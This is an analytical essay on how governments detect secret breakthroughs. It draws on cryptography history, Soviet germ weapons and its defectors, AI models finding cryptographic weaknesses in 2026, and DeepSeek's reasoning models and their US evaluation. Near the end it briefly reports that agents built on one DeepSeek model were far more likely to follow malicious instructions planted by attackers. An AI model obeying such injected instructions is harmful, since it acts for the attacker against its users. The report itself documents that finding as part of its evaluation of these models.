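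Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Two years later they extended it to all 16 rounds of DES, but the attack needed the encryptions of 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker. Trying keys one at a time would take 2⁵⁵ attempts on average. The attack was impractical against DES but broke several other ciphers, and Biham and Shamir noticed that even small changes to the DES tables made DES much more vulnerable to it.

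Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known of the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, IBM agreed to keep its design reasons secret, because publishing them would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers and the United States would lose an advantage. The secret lasted at least 16 years, and possibly longer, since the NSA has never published when it first knew of the method.

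The DES tables were public the whole time and contained evidence of the secret. In 1976 Hellman and colleagues at Stanford noticed that the tables did not look random. They suspected that somebody had planted a weakness, but the designers had in fact made the cipher stronger. Like Flerov with his American journals, the Stanford group correctly recognized that someone was hiding something, but they lacked the idea they needed to work out what it was.

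### What rival governments knew

There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union knew of either discovery before academics did. This absence is only weak evidence that it didn't, since a state that had learned to break other people's ciphers would also have kept that secret.

The KGB could have learned of the work, because it had an agent inside GCHQ while Ellis, Cocks and Williamson were writing their reports. Geoffrey Prime, a Russian linguist, worked there from 1968 to 1977 and spied for the Soviet Union throughout. Nothing public suggests that he saw the reports. He worked on intercepted Russian speech, and colleagues had little reason to show him a mathematical note that the agency itself wasn't using. A spy who had seen Cocks's note would also have had to convince his handlers that a few pages of number theory were worth more than the interception secrets he was already selling.

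It is also uncertain what allies knew. Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977 to 1981, said the agency had known of public-key encryption about a decade before the public did, but the NSA has released no document that settles the question.

### How Washington responded to outside discoveries

The American government learned of public-key encryption mostly by reading about it, as everyone else did. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA to general readers, and thousands of people wrote to MIT for the paper. Officials then had to work out whether they could control research they had neither paid for nor classified.

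In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its authors might break arms-export rules if they presented cryptography papers at a coming conference with foreigners in the audience. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman that they could defend a professor more easily than a student, so in October he read out his students' results himself while they stood beside him. Rivest and his colleagues waited some months before mailing out the MIT paper. A Senate inquiry later concluded that nobody at the NSA had told Meyer to write.

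In April 1978 the government went further and ordered two patent applicants not to disclose their inventions, on pain of up to two years in prison. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, had applied for one on a cheap voice scrambler. Both went to the press. The government withdrew Davida's order within about two months, after his university protested, and Nicolai's in October.

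Inman then tried persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but not demand them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent papers, and the NSA seldom objected.

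This did little to stop publication, but it gave the NSA fairly good information. The agency saw results before they were in print, from authors who were willing to explain them, and its own mathematicians could judge their importance. It learned of research even earlier through grant applications, because the National Science Foundation sent it cryptography proposals for comment. Adleman discovered this in 1980, when the NSA offered to pay for part of his research itself. He objected, fearing that the agency would then control what he could publish.

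The scheme depended on a small field whose members knew they were doing cryptography. A government that wanted to see papers on an AI breakthrough that needs little computing power would first have to say which papers it meant, and Byrnes expects the important ones to look like experiments on toy models. Reading drafts of the tens of thousands of machine-learning papers that appear every year would be a large job, and whoever wrote the important one might not have sent it.

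### The Invention Secrecy Act

The US Patent Office issued the 1978 orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. The office screens applications and shows those that might affect national security to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would do harm, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation. They also need a licence to file abroad within six months of filing at home, which helps prevent them from avoiding an order by applying in another country.

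The Federation of American Scientists, which obtains the figures from the Patent Office, counted just over 6,000 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2022. Most were renewals. Some orders cover inventions made privately without government money, so officials do learn through the law about work they had no part in.

The Patent Office can act only if somebody applies for a patent, and an inventor who uses an algorithm privately has no duty to report it. American courts don't allow patents on abstract mathematics, though they do allow some on machines and processes that use it. A patent also requires the owner to publish the method eventually. A company that can profit from an algorithm on its own servers may well prefer to keep it as a trade secret, and anyone who intends to misuse it may well prefer secrecy too.

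Patent filings often come too late as well. Google first filed for a patent on the Transformer in May 2017, weeks before its researchers posted the paper. MIT applied for its RSA patent in December 1977, when the method was already public. *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), by the mathematician Susan Landau, describes how the US Army obtained a secrecy order in January 1987 on a method for proving identity devised by Shamir and two colleagues in Israel. They had filed six months earlier and had since lectured on the method, so the order required them to warn every American who had heard about it. Officials withdrew the order within days.

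### Attacks found with AI in 2026

AI companies, which have a different relationship to the state than earlier discoverers had, now find cryptographic weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported two attacks found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a candidate for protecting digital signatures against future quantum computers, which human experts had reviewed for two years. In about 60 hours, with a human operator who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, the model cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The other attack was on AES, the cipher that replaced DES, in a form weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still wholly impractical.

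Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing, about what a small company could afford, though only a company with far more money could have trained the model. No one monitoring chips or electricity would have noticed that amount of computing.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave the US government and some companies advance copies of both papers. Neither attack threatened anything in use, so it mattered little who heard first. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A discoverer who wanted a government to believe in a new kind of AI could similarly let officials try it. Ellis could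 not offer such a demonstration because his scheme relied on tables that were impossible to build.

The next disclosure concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards for resisting quantum computers. On 16 November Anthropic sent its results to members of a panel of outside cryptographers. Two weeks later the panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack would need a large quantum computer and, for codes of the sizes people use, vastly more computation than existing attacks. The result matters because it shows that one way of enlarging these codes adds less security than experts had believed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government also saw the work before publication.

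The third case was more serious. On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to new codes. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

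| Result | When outside specialists heard | When the US government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK and weakened AES | June, for HAWK's designers | Before publication | 28 July |
| Lattices | 16 November | Before publication | 30 November |
| Cryptography in use | Not public | During or after the summer | 2 December |

In all three cases, the US government knew before the public did. In the last case, it seems to have known months earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies reportedly had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear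 whether all of them did. Outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of discovery, along with their methods.

Officials appear to have believed the companies quickly, unlike Beria, who was slow to believe his spies. The NSA employs people who have spent their careers on this kind of mathematics, and two rival companies had reached similar results independently. A discoverer with a new general theory of learning would find fewer such experts in government, and a small discoverer would also lack the companies' existing government contacts.

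Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ), told reporters that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called it new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The European Commission and the German authorities reacted publicly only after the American announcement (Claessens, 2026, *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*), and it isn't clear whether anyone had warned them privately.

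Governments outside these circles could learn something from the warning itself. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved methods and temporarily accepted larger versions of older ones. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) inferred from that list that the weakness lies in shorter keys for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and many messaging apps. Wang also suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness for a decade. The history of DES makes this suspicion less far-fetched, but there is little evidence for it, and Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts against it. The inference about shorter keys is shaky too because, as Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone has broken or weakened the methods it told operators to remove, and none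 of them is on the government's approved list for its most sensitive systems.

According to VandeHei, American officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. There is no public information on whether Chinese intelligence knew of the discoveries by December. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but noted that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

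## The Soviet germ weapons programme and the defectors who revealed it

A germ weapons programme, unlike cryptography, needs buildings, equipment and a large staff, but from outside it looks much like a vaccine factory. The Soviet Union relied on this resemblance when it secretly expanded its own programme in the early 1970s. Western governments suspected something from 1979, but had little idea of the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 2003 American officials argued for war in Iraq partly on the word of another defector, who had made up his story.

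### How Biopreparat hid its work

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. It provided for no inspections, and the Soviet government had already decided to cheat. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist who wanted money for genetic research. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon.

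The result was Biopreparat, founded in 1973 as a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines, but funded by the defence ministry. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the whole Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people, including about 30,000 at Biopreparat, in 40 to 50 facilities. Satellites are of limited use for identifying such facilities because the buildings have few distinctive features. Even inside, a visitor sees the same fermenters that dairies and drug companies use.

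Biopreparat also deceived most of its own staff. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, describes the system in slides for the University of Maryland (2013). The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of its work really was. People with more access heard the "closed legend", that they were developing defences against germ weapons. Only those with a special clearance officially knew that they were making weapons, though many others must have guessed. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance, so a foreign spy who recruited an employee at random had less than a 1% chance of getting one of them.

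In 1974 the defence ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory in Leningrad, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could find. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he realised what the laboratory was for only after it was running.

### What the West had before 1989

In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet military had little faith in biological weapons. During the 1970s analysts reportedly became suspicious of a military site in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, because satellite pictures showed tall incinerator chimneys, cold stores, animal pens and a double fence. This account comes from Paperless Archives' *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a sales page for declassified files, so it deserves some caution. A laboratory that tested vaccines on animals would also need most of these things.

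In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Western governments seem to have heard nothing for about six months. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first report to October, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a few lines about a germ accident. That month the CIA noted an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths but thought the evidence was too weak to blame a weapons laboratory.

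When more details came out in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. The United States had collected this evidence months earlier, but analysts saw its significance only after an émigré newspaper reported a place and time they could check.

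In March 1980 a committee of American intelligence agencies concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active weapons programme at Sverdlovsk. The text, available as the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, includes the department's dissent. The department accepted that the accident involved germ weapons stocks, but did not accept that the site was still producing them.

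### Why experts disagreed about Sverdlovsk

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution. People can catch it by eating infected meat, touching infected animals or breathing in spores, but only inhaled spores would point to the military.

The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an interview he gave in his nineties, Meselson explains why he thought the Soviet story about tainted meat might be true. According to textbooks, people fall ill within about a week of exposure, but new cases had appeared for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have blown past in hours, but people could have kept bad meat in a refrigerator and eaten it later. The intelligence analysts had noticed the same problem, and supposed that some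 victims had breathed in spores and others had later eaten meat from infected cattle.

The sources were also weak. Most were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, and an American physicist who was living in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were also accusing the Soviet Union's allies of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others investigated that charge, and it was never substantiated. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

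Meselson had already seen one of the best clues in 1980, when he noticed that four villages where a Soviet veterinary journal had reported animal deaths lay in a straight line. He thought a road might explain the pattern. In 1988 he brought Soviet doctors to the United States to present the meat explanation. He called it "completely plausible", but the CIA called it a deception.

### The admission and the 1994 study

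Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992, as Russia's president, he told President Bush that the deaths came from an accident at a germ weapons site. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible, but he gave few details.

Meselson's team reached the city in June and returned the following year. According to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers started from a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and survivors, read gravestones and collected pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

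The team needed to know where people had been when they breathed in the spores. Five patients who lived and worked in other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. The team therefore mapped where every patient with a known home and workplace had probably been during the daytime that week. Of these 66 people, 57 were in a narrow strip running four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three of the others lived there. Animals had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

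Airport weather records dated the leak to 2 April, the only day between the start of the classes and the first known illness on 4 April when the wind blew along the strip. It seldom did so again that month. The textbooks had also been wrong about how long illness could take to appear, at least after small doses. Some victims fell ill up to 43 days after exposure, which was consistent with old experiments on monkeys. The analysts who suspected a leak had been right, but they had not needed to attribute the later deaths to infected meat.

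The amount of anthrax released remained in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated it from deaths at a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where 2% of the workers died. One set of monkey data suggested that inhaling nine spores would kill 2% of people, which implied a release of four billion spores. Other data implied 150 times as many. The estimates ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, an amount that defensive research might explain. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had estimated up to ten kilograms, and William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The study proved where the anthrax came from, but only insiders could say what Compound 19 had been making.

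### What Pasechnik and Alibek added

In the autumn of 1989 Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum, though Zilinskas dates the defection to March. Christopher Davis, who then worked for British defence intelligence, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that his colleagues were already sure of a substantial secret programme and knew "quite a lot of the bones", but had few details about weapons. Pasechnik described a nationwide network working on plague and smallpox for use against cities. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

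Davis and his colleagues believed Pasechnik quickly, partly because he had run one of the institutes and his account fitted the evidence they already had. They questioned him for months and brought in the Americans early. By April 1990 Margaret Thatcher and President Bush had authorised a protest, which their ambassadors delivered in Moscow in May, about seven months after the defection. Thatcher and Bush kept it private and did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader.

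Biopreparat helped write the Soviet denial. Its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, took the text to the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. In January 1991 Davis and other British and American experts spent two weeks visiting four of the sites. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they found a steel chamber whose light supposedly did not work and whose inner door had heavy dents. Davis thought explosive tests had made the dents, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. Even with a defector's directions, the inspectors came home with strong suspicions but no admission. In September 1992, nearly three years after Pasechnik left, Russia formally admitted breaking the treaty.

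By the time Alibek defected that autumn, the existence of the programme was no longer in doubt, but he had seen far more of it than Pasechnik. According to NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*, the Americans chose Patrick to question him. This was presumably because someone who had made such weapons could spot a false technical detail. In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax. According to Smithson, the CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he exaggerated the quantities. But American visitors to a plant he had once run in Kazakhstan found that it could have made 300 tons in ten months. It was reasonable to believe Alibek about the programme while checking his figures.

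### Curveball and the laboratories that did not exist

Iraq had also hidden a germ weapons programme. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on it before United Nations inspectors exposed it in the 1990s. So a claim that Iraq had restarted it was easy to believe.

The main source for that claim was an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*. He said he had helped build laboratories on trucks, which would explain why satellites had found no new factories. American agencies got his account second-hand from the Germans. In October 2002, relying mainly on him for the mobile laboratories, they went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it did. Secretary of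 State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and that part of his case also rested mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive.

After the invasion, American officials announced that they had found the trucks. British, American and UN specialists determined that the trucks had made hydrogen for weather balloons.

A commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported in March 2005 that Curveball was a fabricator. It said the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraqi weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon's human intelligence service had not even tried to check his story, according to extracts from the report on OnTheIssues. Signs of trouble appeared before October 2002, but analysts were "unduly wedded" to a source who supported what they already assumed.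 The commission found no evidence that any organisation had told him what to say, according to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*.

The commission also stated that analysts had replicated Curveball's laboratories. Aftergood (2006) reports in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that nobody had built anything; apparently there were only drawings.

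### Missed programmes and false alarms

Pasechnik and Curveball both described weapons work in places that looked innocent, and both told analysts roughly what the analysts expected to hear. Fitting what analysts expect is therefore poor evidence by itself that an account is true. The British could question Pasechnik directly and compare his account with years of other evidence, while the Americans could check Curveball's account against little except their own suspicions.

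A government that demands more proof will miss more real programmes. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 suspected laboratories are doing secret work. Informants report 8 of the 10 and wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent laboratories. Officials then hear accusations against about 58 laboratories, and only 14% of the accusations are true. If officials wait for a second, equally reliable and independent informant, they accuse about nine laboratories and are right about six, but they miss four real programmes instead of two. If only one of the 1,000 laboratories is guilty, which is closer to the situation with a rare AI breakthrough, about four in five accusations are false even when two informants agree.

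False alarms can also encourage other countries to build the weapons they fear. Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides describe an American operation that used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States had kept a secret germ weapons programme after 1969. The operation ended in mid-1971, about when the Soviet leadership was approving an expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg found no mention of the operation in the available Politburo papers, so it may have had no effect. But Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that the Soviet Union never believed the Americans would be foolish enough to disarm, and the KGB told Soviet scientists that the United States hadn't.

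### Where the comparison with AI fails

Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet it took 16 years for a senior one to defect. A group of five AI researchers has far fewer people who could reveal its work. But the KGB watched Biopreparat's scientists constantly and let only a handful travel abroad, while most AI researchers can resign or have dinner with a foreign colleague whenever they like. Everyone in a group of five would also know what the work was for.

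The Soviet programme also broke a treaty, which gave Britain and America grounds to demand an explanation and then a visit, and gave troubled insiders a clear wrong to report. No treaty bans finding a better learning algorithm. A researcher's colleagues may therefore see nothing to report, even where the law protects whistleblowers well, and a rival government would have no right to inspect the laboratory.

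An AI informant could, however, offer much better proof than Pasechnik or Curveball. A defector or a spy inside the company might bring out a working copy of the system, which officials could test themselves, as with the HAWK attack. If the informant had only heard about the system from a friend, officials would have only one person's word for it.

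## Reasoning models and DeepSeek, 2023 to 2025: signs in papers and code

The Chinese company DeepSeek put its model DeepSeek-R1 online in January 2025, where any official could download and test it. Senior American officials said they were surprised, although DeepSeek had published the core of the training method eleven months earlier. The episode is a good test of how much early warning a government can get from published research.

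### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is an LLM that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This requires problems whose answers a computer can check, but not human-written solutions.

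DeepSeek calls its version group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that February. For each problem the model writes a group of answers. A program gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then computes the answer's advantage:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the answers with positive advantages and less likely to write text like the others. It also limits how far the model can shift in one step. The usual method at the time needed a second neural network to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves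 much computing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied GRPO to its large model V3 without giving it any human examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer. As it learned to go back and check its work, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. This experimental version's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added more stages of training to make R1.

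### What outsiders could see, and when

| Date | Public sign | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | Press reports of Q* at OpenAI | None known |
| February to August 2024 | DeepSeek's papers on GRPO, cheaper training and its chip cluster | None known |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | American and British AI safety institutes had early access |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 | Some Pentagon staff reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot that autumn |
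| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and its paper | Public surprise, then questions in Congress |

The first sign was a leak in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters, citing two anonymous people, reported that staff researchers had warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity (RNZ, *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard*, 2023). One of the two said that a system called Q*, "given vast computing resources", could solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters could not check this, according to the extract in OODA Loop. OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email, Fortune (2023) reported. But a source told The Verge that the board had never received a warning letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned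 internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*.

An attentive government could have learned from this that OpenAI had a project on mathematical reasoning and that some of its staff were excited, but not how the method worked. Outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, with a search method called A*, but they could not check. The American government could have asked OpenAI directly, though neither has said that this happened.

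DeepSeek's papers of 2024 contained far more detail but attracted less attention. *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. In May the company's paper on its V2 model reported training costs 42.5% lower than those of its earlier model. In August another paper described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100. A specialist who read all three would have known that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, was good at saving compute and had a reinforcement learning method that needed relatively little of it.

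Even so, the specialist would have had little reason to expect R1, because a gain of five percentage points looks like ordinary progress. The jump on AIME came from a much larger model with different training data, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the pattern fits Gundlach and colleagues' warning that an idea may look modest until somebody tries it at scale. DeepSeek tested its approach on a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) before applying it to the full model, which has 671 billion.

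The American government heard about OpenAI's work before the public did. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in August The Information reported that OpenAI had shown it to national security officials that summer. OpenAI released the result as o1-preview on 12 September and said that it had given the American and British AI safety institutes early access to a research version. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users but disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that scores rose with more training and more time to think. Every rival laboratory and government could learn from this that the approach worked. Ten weeks later DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online and claimed results close to o1-preview's on mathematics.

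R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, but did slightly worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. DeepSeek's app soon became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, and investors sold technology shares.

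### How surprised the American government was

In the last week of January, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was asking reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) also quotes a suggestion circulating in the Capitol that China might be lying. By then anyone with suitable hardware could have run the model to test its abilities. It was more reasonable to doubt the reported training cost.

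Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford, said in a Hoover Institution discussion that DeepSeek had surprised markets and the CIA but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, adds that officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although some Pentagon employees had reportedly used the chatbot since the autumn. Its list of missed signs begins in 2023, with Chinese press profiles of the company and its "massive" new office of 1,950 square metres. The article also mentions that Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs.

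Most of these signs would also have fit dozens of other Chinese start-ups. The evidence that American intelligence missed DeepSeek is thin. Neither Zegart nor *The Cipher Brief* cites a classified assessment, and officials may have had reasons to appear surprised. But if Zegart is right, people whom the CIA could have asked already had the information. During the fission years, scientists such as Harteck and Groth wrote to their governments unprompted, but Stanford's professors may not have thought a competent Chinese laboratory was worth reporting.

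### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of training R1 until September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It put the cost at $294,000, assuming that each of the 512 H800 chips it used rented for $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model, V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
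| Experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The $294,000 figure covers only the last three rows. The base model cost 19 times as much, according to DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier research, failed experiments or trial runs on DeepSeek's A100s, and a company that owns its chips pays for them even when they are idle. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also mentions reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. If the researchers were right, OpenAI would have borne part of the cost.

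V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the standard estimate of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixth of GPT-4's compute but more than 30 times what a small company could afford. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips for just under two months, so governments could in principle have detected the training run through satellites and chip sales.

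The step from V3 to R1 was much closer to a breakthrough that needs little computing power. It took 147,000 H800 hours, which would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed, but the true figure must be well below that because the chips are never fully busy. The cost was only a little above a small company's upper range. A start-up with access to somebody else's base model could have done it. R1's abilities then spread to much smaller machines. DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its own models had produced. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and runs on a laptop.

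American policy may have encouraged this kind of research. Mike Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told The Washington Times (2025) that export controls push Chinese engineers to look for "alternative pathways and novel solutions". Barnett had made the same point about limits on compute in general. If they are right, restricting chips reduces the physical evidence and also gives researchers a reason to find methods that need fewer chips.

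### How American officials tested DeepSeek's models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the US government's first public evaluation of DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. It compared three of them, including R1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average, which weakened the idea that DeepSeek's models were unusually cheap to use.

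In the evaluation's security tests, software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published a more careful evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI combined 16 benchmarks using a method from school examinations, in which the chance that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. On the resulting scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so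 GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. On one of these, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 was up to 53% cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

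CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to look good. In the 2025 announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American AI "dominates". The 2026 result deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own figures to check its set-up. According to The Cipher Brief, others estimate the gap for open Chinese models at three to six months.

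CAISI has since tested other Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. These tests give American officials a fast and credible second opinion on any model they can download. But CAISI can only test a Chinese model after somebody releases it or a spy steals it. Officials also learn little from a score about how the developer achieved it, so they might judge a model to be eight months behind without noticing that its method would be far more useful on larger machines.

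### Forecasting breakthroughs from publications

American intelligence agencies had tried to automate the earlier part of the job. From 2011 to 2017 their research funding body, IARPA, ran FUSE, a programme that looked for emerging technologies in papers and patents in English and Chinese. Its hypothesis, according to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, was that a new technology leaves "discernible traces" in public literature. A follow-up programme, ForeST, added forecasts from thousands of scientists and engineers.

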